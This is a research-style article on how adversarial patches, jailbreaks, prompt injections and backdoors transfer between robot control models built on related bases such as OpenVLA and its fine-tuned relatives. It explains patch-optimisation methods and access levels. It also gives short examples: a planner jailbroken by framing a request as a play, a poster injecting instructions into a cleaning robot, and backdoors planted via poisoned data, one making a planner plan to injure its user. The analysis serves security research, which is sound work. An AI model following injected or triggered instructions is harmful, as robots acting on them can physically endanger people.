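# Transfer of adversarial attacks and jailbreaks between robots built on related models

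## How large models control robots and how they are attacked

An adversarial attack on a robot is an input designed to cause the model controlling the robot to make a mistake or carry out a command it was trained to refuse. The input can be a printed pattern in view of the camera or a few sentences in the instruction. An attack transfers if the attacker prepares it on one model (the surrogate) and it works on another (the victim).

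Transfer matters in robotics because many robots use the same or related models. Laboratories often start from a published model and fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, usually from their own robot. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA, a robot model that anyone can download, as the backbone of many later works. Other robots send the instructions they receive to a commercial language model, and robots from several makers may rely on the same one.

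### Language models as planners

A language-model planner is a language model that chooses a robot's steps by writing code or calling functions. The robot's builder gives the model a list of functions, such as walking to a point on a map or closing the gripper. The model often receives camera images too. If a user asks for a cup from the kitchen, the model writes a short program that calls these functions. Ordinary control software then works out the path and the motor currents. The model may have learnt to refuse some requests, but the control software does not necessarily check what a function call is for.

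How well a large model controls a robot depends on how much of the control it handles itself. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team connected language models to robots in several ways and found that the models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple orientation tools.

By late 2026 general-purpose models could drive robots much more directly. In September an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) called the result after five iterations astonishingly good. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a broader test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which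 language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task in five episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Over ten tasks GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode with the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

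Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on the company's own index of robot policies (trained models that decide a robot's next action), ahead of every dedicated robot-control architecture. The models in the humanoid test still count as planners, since they act by writing code that other software runs. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, lists long delays between commands and lower reliability than established robotic systems as limitations.

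### One camera frame through a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements several times a second, without an intermediate program. OpenVLA is the easiest to follow because its weights (the numbers that training sets), code and training data are public.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a robot-control model that takes in each camera frame as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders each divide the image into small tiles and turn every tile into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, mainly captures what things are, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, adds finer information about where they are. The model joins the two embeddings for each tile, so a frame becomes 256 embeddings of 2,176 numbers each.

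A small network called the projector then converts each embedding into the format the language backbone uses for words. OpenVLA's backbone, the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, represents each word as a list of 4,096 numbers. The backbone treats the image as 256 extra words and processes them together with the instruction.

The last part is the action head, which turns the backbone's internal features into a movement command. For a single arm, the command has seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA has no separate network for this. It replaces the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary with action tokens, each of which stands for a narrow range of values. These ranges are 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. If that interval ran from −2.56 to +2.56 centimetres along one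 axis, each bin would cover 0.2 millimetres. The backbone outputs seven action tokens one after another, software converts them back to numbers, the arm moves, and the camera supplies the next frame.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the chain as one nested function, which in words is

action = action head(backbone(projector(vision encoder(image)), instruction)).

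This nesting is why so many attacks target the encoder. OpenVLA takes one camera view and no readings from the arm's own sensors, so the backbone has no second source to correct a distorted embedding. Training scores only action tokens, so OpenVLA also doesn't learn to refuse in words. Attacks on such models therefore try to corrupt the movement, whereas an attack on a planner often has to overcome a refusal first.

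### The model families and their ancestry

Six VLAs recur in the research on transfer. The table lists each one's ancestor model, the public vision-language model its makers started with, before any training on robot actions.

| Model | Makers | Ancestor model | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford University, UC Berkeley, Toyota Research Institute and others | Prismatic-7B | No separate network; the backbone outputs action tokens |
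| OpenVLA-OFT | Stanford University | Prismatic-7B, by way of OpenVLA | Small network that outputs continuous values by regression |
| UniVLA | University of Hong Kong, OpenDriveLab, AgiBot | Prismatic-7B | Abstract action tokens, which a small decoder turns into movements |
| CronusVLA (7B) | University of Science and Technology of China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Prismatic design, with OpenVLA's training recipe | Diffusion decoder |
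| π0 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | Flow matching |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | Flow matching |

OpenVLA fine-tuned Prismatic-7B on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets from many laboratories. It also retrained the vision encoder, which builders of vision-language models often leave frozen, and found that step crucial to good performance. OpenVLA's encoder thus started as a copy of Prismatic's but changed during training, so someone who develops an attack on the public Prismatic model is working with a related but not identical encoder.

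OpenVLA-OFT is the model most closely related to OpenVLA. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted OpenVLA with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They replaced the action tokens with a separate network that produces all seven numbers for eight time steps at once. Average success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark described below, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times faster. In those tests the robot carried out all eight steps before the model generated the next actions.

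Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built UniVLA from Prismatic-7B, the model underlying OpenVLA, rather than from OpenVLA itself. The two models therefore share encoders and a backbone but had different robot training. UniVLA was trained to predict abstract "latent" actions learnt from video, including video of people. Each prediction consists of four tokens from a codebook of 16, which allows 65,536 combinations, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁶ for OpenVLA's seven tokens. A decoder with 10.8 million parameters turns UniVLA's tokens into movements for a particular robot.

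CronusVLA's exact relation to OpenVLA is less clear. *CronusVLA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter version built on Llama 2 with SigLIP and DINOv2. The model was first trained on single frames, following OpenVLA's protocol with 27 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, and then taught to use several past frames as well. Its decoder works by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a movement remains. The paper does not state whether the single-frame model used OpenVLA's released weights or was trained anew with the same recipe. It cites OpenVLA when mentioning the "pretrained basic model" and notes that the method can start from published checkpoints. In either case, CronusVLA is closely related to OpenVLA, so an attack that transfers between them is weak evidence about robots built on less closely related models. A smaller version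 keeps both encoders but replaces Llama 2 with the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

The π models come from a different line of models. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, as the backbone of π0 and flow matching as its method for producing actions. Flow matching, like diffusion, refines random noise into a trajectory over several steps. Unlike OpenVLA, π0 also takes in readings of the robot's own state. π0's successor, π0.5, keeps PaliGemma and flow matching.

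### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern optimised to make a model err when the pattern is in view. For example, a colourful card laid beside the plate might make the arm miss the carrot and close its gripper on empty air. The patch replaces part of the image. If *x* is the clean frame, *δ* the patch and *m* a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the model receives (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*δ*.

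An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the whole image or to the instruction. When the image is attacked, the model receives *x* + *σ*, where every pixel of *σ* stays within a limit small enough that a person would not notice the change. The perturbation might make the arm reach for the blue cup when the user asked for the red one. A few characters added to the instruction could have the same effect. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes pixel-level changes as often impractical in the physical world, because the attacker may have no way to alter the image between camera and model. An attacker who uses a printed patch does not need that access.

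Many of these attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the robot fails its task in any way. A targeted attack has to produce one particular movement, so it is a stricter test of transfer.

A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that a model does what it was trained to refuse. For example, an office robot's planner might refuse requests to enter the staff kitchen, but write the route when a visitor describes the trip as a scene in a play. Researchers have automated the search for such wordings, and one of their methods, RoboPAIR, is aimed at robots.

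In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in text, images or sound that the model receives, without talking to the robot. The model follows the instruction as if the user had given it. For example, a cleaning robot might leave a floor half cleaned because it passed a poster with an instruction for robots to return to their charging station.

### What the attacker can get at

With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust a patch in the direction that does the most damage. In 2024, Wang and colleagues published two untargeted white-box patch attacks on OpenVLA. One pushed the action tokens as far as possible from their correct values. The other acted on the first three numbers of the command, which set the direction of the arm's movement. Both attacks needed the encoder and backbone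 weights.

In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Xu and colleagues designed a grey-box patch attack that requires the encoder's weights but not the backbone or any knowledge of which arm the model controls. It pushes the embeddings of the patched image away from those of the clean image and disrupts their alignment with the instruction's embeddings. This requires much less of an attacker than the 2024 attacks did, but the attacker still has to obtain the encoder.

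An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the responses. Lu and colleagues distinguish between querying the victim repeatedly to learn from its responses and preparing the attack on another model, then relying on transfer. Published weights make transfer attractive, because anyone who downloads OpenVLA has white-box access to a relative of every robot policy derived from it.

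### LIBERO and BridgeData V2

Many studies of attacks on VLAs measure the damage on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm carries out household-style tasks. They use four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout of the scene, Object varies the things to handle, Goal varies the aim of the task, and Long contains tasks with many steps. Each suite comes with 500 expert demonstrations for fine-tuning.

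Builders often fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each LIBERO suite, as Kim and colleagues did, so "OpenVLA on LIBERO" can mean four sets of weights. A patch that works on all four has already transferred between closely related models. Success rates also vary between suites without any attack. Fine-tuned OpenVLA completes 88.4% of attempts on Object but only 53.7% on Long. Results reported under the same model name can also differ between versions of a paper. The 2025 text on CronusVLA gives an average success rate of 86.2%, while the conference version, *Towards Efficient and Robust Manipulation via Multi-Frame Vision-Language-Action Modeling* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives 97.0%.

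BridgeData V2 contains recorded demonstrations on a real WidowX arm. OpenVLA used it for early experiments, and CronusVLA used it for the later stage of training. The recordings don't change in response to a policy's actions, so testing an attack on the frames alone measures only how far the predicted movements stray from the recorded ones. Researchers have to run the policy in a simulator or on a real arm to learn whether the robot would still complete a task, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

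## What it means for an attack to transfer

An artefact, such as a patch, a perturbation or a fixed wording, transfers only if it works on the victim exactly as the attacker prepared it on the surrogate, with no adjustments based on the victim's responses. Someone who tries twenty patches on the victim and keeps the best one has used the victim to prepare the attack, and that patch's success rate will overstate how well a patch prepared on a surrogate usually works.

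Lu and colleagues' definition separates preparation from testing. The attacker picks the patch that most changes the surrogate's internal features. The researchers then measure how much damage the same patch does to a family of victim policies that were not used to choose it.

Researchers also call some patches universal, meaning they work in many scenes and positions. This is separate from transfer, because a universal patch may work on only one model.

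### Reusing an artefact and reusing a method

An attack method can work on every robot even if no single prompt, suffix or patch does. RoboPAIR users, for instance, run its search afresh on each robot, so success on several robots may mean a different wording for each. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) note in *MuTRAP*, a Binghamton University paper on robot planners, that suffixes and patches optimised against language models and VLAs often work on only one input. Attackers must then repeat the optimisation for each new prompt.

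An attacker who reruns a method on each victim needs access to every one, either to its weights or through repeated queries that the owner might notice. The attacker has to prepare a transferable artefact only once. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, pointed out that an attacker could share a finished patch online for other people to print. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, add that monitoring a robot's queries cannot reveal an attacker who never queries it. When a paper reports that an attack works on five models, it therefore matters whether the researchers optimised a separate patch for each model or used the same patch on all five.

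### Early work on image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels in ways a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The changes might have worked only because of how that one network was trained, so they tested whether other networks also misclassified the images.

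In a test on small networks that classify handwritten digits, adversarial examples transferred between networks, but much less well to a network with different training data. Networks A and B had different layer sizes but were trained on the same half of the training images. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the other half. The researchers altered digits until A misclassified all of them, then tested B and C on the same digits. B misclassified 26.2% and C 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength produced error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, so the effect on C was small. When the researchers increased the strength of the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, B misclassified 98% and C 43%. Random noise of that strength still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits.

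Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to other kinds of classifier. They counted an example as transferring from model *f* to model *f′* if the change made for *f* also changed the answer of *f′*. For each kind of classifier, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression models, which are simple linear classifiers, misclassified at least 94% of the examples made on one another, and neural networks at least 49%. Across different kinds of classifier, the neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the model they came from.

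The same researchers attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a surrogate on the answers to 800 queries, so the attack required contact with the victim. The Amazon and Google classifiers misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples prepared on the surrogate.

Brown and colleagues moved from faint changes to a conspicuous sticker that works in many scenes. When they put one beside a banana, a classifier that had labelled the image a banana with 97% confidence labelled it a toaster with 99% confidence. They had designed that sticker using five classifiers, including this one. To test transfer, they designed a sticker using four classifiers and tried it on a fifth, where it was far more effective than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster. However, on a phone app that they had not used in the design, a printed sticker worked only when it filled a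 significant part of the image. They suggested that this was partly because they had not optimised the sticker for printing.

The toaster patch was targeted, and targeted attacks are usually harder to transfer. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes experiments in which untargeted attacks transferred easily between models of the same kind, while targeted attacks still caused mistakes but not the intended label. Similarly, a patch designed to steer one robot's arm to a particular place might only make another robot's arm miss.

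### How closely the two models are related

The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* ranks three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest: between networks of the same design trained on different data, between networks of different designs trained for the same task, and between networks trained for different tasks. Robot policies can be more closely related than any of these networks because makers often start from the same trained weights, whereas the networks in the 2013 experiment were all trained from scratch.

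The table sets out five degrees of relatedness, from closest to most distant. A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights.

| Relation | What surrogate and victim share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | All weights | Two robots running OpenVLA as released |
| Sibling fine-tunes | Base model and fine-tuning recipe | OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO Spatial, and on LIBERO Long |
| New fine-tuning recipe | Base model | OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT |
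| Shared ancestor only | Public vision-language model | OpenVLA and UniVLA |
| No shared ancestor | At most some components or data | OpenVLA and π0 |

If the attacker and victim use the same checkpoint, the attacker has white-box access to the victim's model, and the only open question is whether the patch still works in a new scene or on a new robot. CronusVLA could belong under "new fine-tuning recipe" or "shared ancestor only", depending on whether its makers started from OpenVLA's weights. An attacker can also prepare the patch on the ancestor, as Pang and colleagues did. Even models without a shared ancestor can have similar parts. For example, the vision encoder of π0's ancestor is based on SigLIP, which OpenVLA also uses.

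Fine-tuning may barely change the parts of a model that a patch exploits. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared OpenVLA-OFT's weights before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO and on real robot recordings. The weights of the vision encoder, projector and language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and of the part that processes the arm's own sensor readings. A patch that distorts the encoder's output would therefore act on nearly the same encoder in a sibling model. A maker who heavily retrains the whole model could change the encoder much more.

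Lu and colleagues measured relatedness by comparing features. They gave a surrogate and a victim the same images and fitted one linear map, *A*, from the surrogate's visual features to the victim's. The map explained about 65% of the variation. They then showed that if such a map holds up to a limited error *ε*,

change in victim's features ≥ *σ* × change in surrogate's features − *ε*,

where *σ* is the factor by which *A* scales the direction it preserves worst. With a large *σ* and a small *ε*, a patch that greatly disturbs the surrogate must also disturb the victim. If *σ* is close to zero, the inequality guarantees almost nothing. The evidence for a shared structure is the overall fit and the near-perfect correlation along the best-aligned directions, and neither settles how large *σ* is. A change in features also has to alter the movement enough to spoil the task.

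### Differences in task, setting, robot and maker

An attack may fail even on an identical model because the robot is performing a different task. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) considers an attacker who optimises a patch on a public VLA, using recordings of various tasks, and then uses it on tasks for which the attacker has no data. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's fine-tuned weights. The patch therefore has to work on both a new task and a changed model, and if it failed, one couldn't tell from that failure alone which change was responsible.

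Moving an attack from simulation to reality adds variation in printing, lighting and camera angle. In the main results of Lu and colleagues, "physical" means that the surrogate was trained on BridgeData V2's recordings of a real arm. The victims still performed LIBERO tasks in a simulator, so "physical" in a results table may not refer to a printed patch.

Transfer also depends on the robot's body. An attacker who wants a particular movement has to allow for how the victim robot's arm moves, whereas an untargeted patch may only need to corrupt the image. Cameras can be an obstacle for both kinds of attack. The π0.5 policy that Pang and colleagues attacked uses one camera facing the scene and another at the wrist, so they optimised a separate patch for each view.

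Another manufacturer may have fine-tuned the model on private data, given a planner different instructions or added checks to the control software. The attacker may not know which base model the manufacturer used, and Pang and colleagues expect the danger to shrink considerably if manufacturers keep this secret.

### Net effect

Any patch can make a robot fail by covering something it needs to see or by distracting the model. The net effect is the loss of task success beyond what a random patch of the same size causes:

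net effect = success with a random patch − success with the optimised patch.

Suppose a robot completes 95% of its tasks with no patch, 70% with a random patch, and 40% with a patch that an attacker optimised on another model. The optimised patch lowers success by 55 percentage points, but the random patch alone lowers it by 25, so only the remaining 30 points are due to the optimisation and count as evidence of transfer.

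Without the random patch for comparison, a researcher would credit all 55 points to transfer. Even a patch that did not transfer could appear to cause a 25-point drop. It might do the same on many unrelated models, and so seem to work everywhere.

The correction can be large. In tests by Pang and colleagues, OpenVLA completed 68.75% of LIBERO tasks without a patch, 48.98% with random noise covering 5% of the image, and 33.2% with a patch optimised on the ancestor model using LIBERO images. The net effect of the optimised patch was therefore about 16 points, out of a total loss of almost 36. A plain grey patch left success at 48.15%, so covering part of the image did as much harm as the noise. Models differ in how well they tolerate obstruction, and random patches lowered π0.5's success rate by only two points, so the control has to use the same victim as the attack.

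In their main results, Lu and colleagues compare their patch with no patch and with patches from earlier attack methods, but not with a random patch. They chose positions that would not hide the objects in the scene, which should reduce the harm from obstruction. The earlier patches also offer a rough comparison because they too put a strange pattern in view, but neither this comparison nor the choice of positions replaces a test with a random patch in the same position.

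Net effect is also limited because an adversarial patch cannot remove more success than the random patch leaves. Pang and colleagues found a net effect of 27.2 points on LIBERO's Spatial suite but only 8.3 on Long. With the random patch, OpenVLA completed 66.2% of Spatial tasks and 21.5% of Long tasks. The adversarial patch removed 41% of the remaining success on Spatial and 39% on Long, so most of the gap in net effect may come from the different starting points. Pang and colleagues attribute it to Spatial tasks' greater dependence on locating objects precisely.

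Tests of jailbreak transfer need a similar control. If a planner carries out the harmful request when someone asks plainly, then carrying it out after the jailbreak doesn't show that the wording transferred.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be an object or a word that has no such effect on an untampered model. A backdoor spreads when people copy the tampered weights, whereas a transferable patch exploits weaknesses that the victim model acquired in ordinary training.

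In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in OpenVLA by altering 0.31% of the demonstrations used to fine-tune it. The attacker can tamper with a little of the data but has no access to the model or the training code. When a red mark appeared in the camera image, the robot opened its gripper within 0.05 seconds in at least 98.67% of trials. Without the mark, it kept at least 98.5% of its normal task success, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the backdoor.

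Backdoors can look like transfer if someone tampers with a base model before its release. Zhou and colleagues trained a VLA to misbehave when it saw an object such as a blue mug, planting the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning barely changes. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. On LIBERO Spatial, the resulting policy completed 95.6% of tasks without the trigger and 2.0% with it. An untampered policy completed 96.2% with the trigger in view. The same mug could therefore disable many robots built on the tampered release, but it wouldn't disable a robot built on a clean copy of the model.

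A backdoor does not always spread between robots that share a base model. Al Nahian and colleagues left the central language model clean and put their backdoor in a small set of added parameters that adapt it to one robot's work. In their household simulation, a nonsense word in the instruction made the planner produce a plan to injure the user. Another robot could send requests to the same central model without being affected, as long as its own added parameters were clean.

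## Patches carried from one robot policy to its fine-tuned relatives

An attacker who prepares a patch on OpenVLA's published weights will often face a robot running a fine-tuned version. Whether the patch still works on that version depends largely on which part of the model the attacker optimised it against. The first patches for VLAs targeted OpenVLA's final output, its action tokens. A later attack, UPA-RFAS, targets the visual features that the model computes before those tokens and that its fine-tuned relatives inherit.

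### Three attacks on OpenVLA's movements

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA with full access to its weights. The usual attack on classifiers only tries to make the model choose a wrong class. OpenVLA's classes are the 256 bins for each number in the movement command, and neighbouring bins differ by less than 1% of the largest possible movement. A patch that pushes the model into the next bin therefore causes an error but barely changes the arm's movement. To address this problem, the researchers designed three attacks that take account of where the arm goes.

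With UADA (untargeted action discrepancy attack), the attacker tries to cause the largest possible error. For each number under attack, the method finds the end of the allowed range farther from the correct value. It then averages the bin values, weighted by the probability the model gives each bin, and adjusts the patch to move that average toward the far end. For example, if the arm should move slightly left, the patch pushes it hard to the right.

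UPA (untargeted position-aware attack) is meant to send the arm in the wrong direction. It treats the first three numbers of the command as a vector, turns the predicted vector away from the correct one and moves their endpoints apart. With TMA (targeted manipulation attack), the attacker chooses a value, such as zero movement along one axis, and optimises the patch until the model outputs that value whatever the scene.

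Wang and colleagues prepared patches on the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO Long, then tested them on that copy and the three fine-tuned for the other LIBERO suites, with 500 attempts per suite. The patch covered 5% of the image and hid neither the objects nor the robot. The models failed 23.5% of attempts without a patch and 28.3% with random noise. UADA patches targeting the three position numbers raised failure to 100% in every suite, about 72 percentage points above random noise. UPA patches averaged 89.7%. But the baseline, an ordinary misclassification patch, averaged 99.8%, so the choice of objective made little difference between these copies.

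They also made patches on the original OpenVLA, using BridgeData V2's recordings of a real arm, and tested them on the same four LIBERO models. UADA applied to the position numbers again caused 100% failure, and UPA caused 70.7%.

*VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports a re-run of the same attacks, with the Spatial copy of OpenVLA as the surrogate, that supports the first of these results but contradicts the second. UADA patches made in simulation caused failure rates of 92.2% to 99.8% on the three siblings. UADA patches made from BridgeData V2 caused only 36% failure on average across the four OpenVLA models, compared with 32% for random noise. The re-run used a shorter optimisation, which may explain part of the gap from the earlier result. Lu and colleagues list a 0% success rate for the same attack, but all their figures for these earlier patches match Wang and colleagues' to the decimal, so they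 don't seem to be an independent check. The evidence that patches transfer between siblings is therefore strong when the attacker has simulated images like the victim's, but contested when the attacker has only recordings from elsewhere.

The results for TMA are harder to interpret because a robot can fail without making the movement the attacker chose. When Wang and colleagues set the target to zero, average failure ranged from 67.6% to 100% in simulation, depending on which numbers they attacked, but these rates don't show how often the robot made the chosen movement. *TRAP* (2026) describes a stricter test on VLAs that produce intermediate reasoning, such as a list of subtasks or a planned path, before they move. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task, such as picking up a can when the user had asked for an orange.

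Patches prepared on a fine-tuned MolmoAct checkpoint succeeded in 48.05% of attempts on that checkpoint and 18.39% on the one without that fine-tuning. For InstructVLA patches, success fell from 33.10% to 9.20% on a variant that also received readings of the robot's own state. The targeted patches lost well over half their effect even between such close relatives. Some control did transfer, since random noise succeeded in about 1% and 3% of attempts on the two models in the main tests.

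Wang and colleagues also tried a printed UADA patch on a real UR10e arm, with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate or turning a pot upright. Across 100 trials, the robot failed 43% of the time. They counted only tasks the robot could complete without the patch and report no trials with a random patch, so some of these failures may come from obstruction or ordinary unreliability.

### Why patches fitted to one action head tend not to carry over

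The supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* contains a black-box test on LLaRA, a robot model not derived from OpenVLA. The researchers pasted their OpenVLA patches into the top-left corner of the image while LLaRA attempted simulated tasks at four levels of difficulty. Without a patch, LLaRA failed 10.0% to 66.2% of attempts, depending on the level. The patches raised the failure rate by 1.3 to 15.3 percentage points, about 7 on average.

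The supplement describes these increases as significant but gives no result for a random patch on LLaRA. Random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by about 5 points in the main tests, so much of the effect could come from the patches blocking part of the image. The text also attributes three of the four increases it highlights to a different attack or set of training images than the table does. The test therefore provides little evidence that the patches transfer to an unrelated model.

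Part of the reason is that an attacker optimises a UADA patch by tracing the error back from the probabilities of the 256 bins, through the language backbone and the vision encoder, to the pixels. The patch can come to depend on any peculiarity along that path, including how OpenVLA's last layer divides probability among the bins. A victim with a different action head doesn't have that layer, so the patch loses whatever effect relied on it. The patch may still distort the visual features, but the attacker never optimised for that directly.

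Xu and colleagues didn't test UADA and UPA on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 because the attacks depend heavily on OpenVLA's design. An attacker can't prepare such a patch on a model without action bins, but experiments are needed to show whether a patch already prepared on OpenVLA would work against one.

*VLA-Hijack* re-ran the UADA patch attack and also tested random noise on every victim. The patch, made in simulation on OpenVLA's Spatial copy, had a net effect of about 63 points on the three OpenVLA siblings. The net effect was about 12 points on the four UniVLA models, which share only an ancestor with OpenVLA and produce abstract action tokens, and about 3 points on CronusVLA, which has a diffusion decoder. Fine-tuning for a new suite barely weakened the patch, but most of its effect vanished on models that had different robot training and produced actions differently. Because these two factors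 changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

OpenVLA-OFT is a useful intermediate case because it starts from OpenVLA's weights but has a new action head. Kim and colleagues also changed the backbone to compute a series of movements in one pass, with every position able to draw on every other, instead of producing one token at a time. The vision encoder and projector carry over from OpenVLA. When the researchers skipped OpenVLA's robot training and applied their recipe directly to the model OpenVLA was built from, average success on LIBERO fell by 5.2 points, so the finished policy relies on something it inherits from OpenVLA. An attack on those inherited features might still work with the new action head.

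### How UPA-RFAS disturbs shared features

Lu and colleagues designed UPA-RFAS (universal patch attack via robust feature, attention and semantics) for this purpose. They give the surrogate the same image with and without the patch and compare the projector's output embeddings. One part of the objective increases the total difference between the two sets of embeddings. A second, contrastive part makes each patched image less similar to its clean version, relative to the other images in the batch. The first part mostly controls how far the features move, and the second controls the direction.

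Three additions are meant to make the patch less dependent on the surrogate:

- While optimising the patch, the attacker repeatedly adds a faint perturbation to the image that counteracts it, then strengthens the patch against this resistance. Image-classifier research had found that adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates trained to resist attack, and this procedure imitates such a surrogate without retraining a large robot model. The finished patch works without the perturbation.
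- An attention term draws the backbone's attention from the most relevant words of the instruction to the patch and away from the rest of the scene.
- A semantic term makes the patch's features resemble words for common actions and directions, and differ from the instruction the robot has received.

None of these terms refers to a movement command, so the attacker does not need action bins. Pang and colleagues class the attack as transfer-based because it requires white-box access to a surrogate VLA.

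The case for shared features rests on the linear map *A* from the surrogate's visual features to the victim's, which achieved an R² of about 0.654. Lu and colleagues assume that

victim's features = surrogate's features × *A* + remainder.

Adding a patch changes both sides. The change in the victim's features equals the change in the surrogate's features multiplied by *A*, plus the change in the remainder. Multiplying by *A* can shrink a change to no less than σ_min times its size, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of *A*. They also assume that the remainder changes by at most *ε*. In the worst case that change points in exactly the opposite direction and cancels part of the shift. This is the source of their bound:

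victim shift ≥ σ_min × surrogate shift − *ε*.

Suppose a patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 and *ε* is 2. If σ_min is 0.5, the victim's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If σ_min is 0.1, the lower bound is −1, which is uninformative because the size of a shift can't be negative.

The paper reports neither σ_min nor *ε*, so readers can't tell which of these cases applies to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two models share a low-dimensional part of their feature spaces. If so, *A* might shrink feature changes outside that part almost to zero, and σ_min would be close to zero. A patch could still transfer by moving features along the shared directions, but the inequality would not explain the transfer.

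The guarantee is even weaker for the sum of the absolute changes, which is the quantity the attack increases. For that sum, the bound divides σ_min by the square root of the number of features. An OpenVLA embedding has 4,096 numbers after the projector, so σ_min is divided by 64 even for a single embedding.

A large shift in features does not necessarily make the robot fail, either. The backbone may make little use of the features that shifted, or the command may change in a way that the task tolerates. When Wang and colleagues used TMA to hold one of the arm's rotations at zero, the robot still picked up a bowl because the task required no change in orientation. A robot also receives new camera images as it moves and can sometimes correct an earlier error. Lu and colleagues note that trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for disturbed decisions on real arms.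 The theory makes transfer plausible, but showing that it happens requires measuring task success.

### From OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT

Lu and colleagues attacked an OpenVLA-OFT model fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites together, and a set of four OpenVLA-OFT models fine-tuned on one suite each. They tested two patches against both kinds of model. One patch was prepared on the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO Long, and the other on the original OpenVLA using real-world images from BridgeData V2.

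The paper labels the second patch "physical", but its results also come from the LIBERO simulator. A separate test on a real arm consisted of only nine attempts, all of which failed. The table gives average task success over the four suites, with 100 attempts in each. "Earlier patches" covers six versions of UADA, TMA and the misclassification attack.

| Victim | Images used to make the patch | No patch | Earlier patches | UPA-RFAS |
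|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, suites tuned together | Simulated | 98.25% | 41.25–69.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, suites tuned together | Real-world | 98.25% | 65.00–91.25% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, suites tuned separately | Simulated | 97.00% | 60.75–78.25% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, suites tuned separately | Real-world | 97.00% | 84.50–90.25% | 61.50% |

UPA-RFAS did more damage than every earlier patch in all four comparisons. Its most striking result was cutting the jointly tuned model's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, partly because that model was unusually easy to attack. The earlier UADA patch cut the same model's success rate to 41.25%, slightly lower than the rates of the separately tuned models under UPA-RFAS. Lu and colleagues describe the separately tuned models as further from the surrogate in data and behaviour, but no experiment isolates why the jointly tuned model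 was so much easier to attack.

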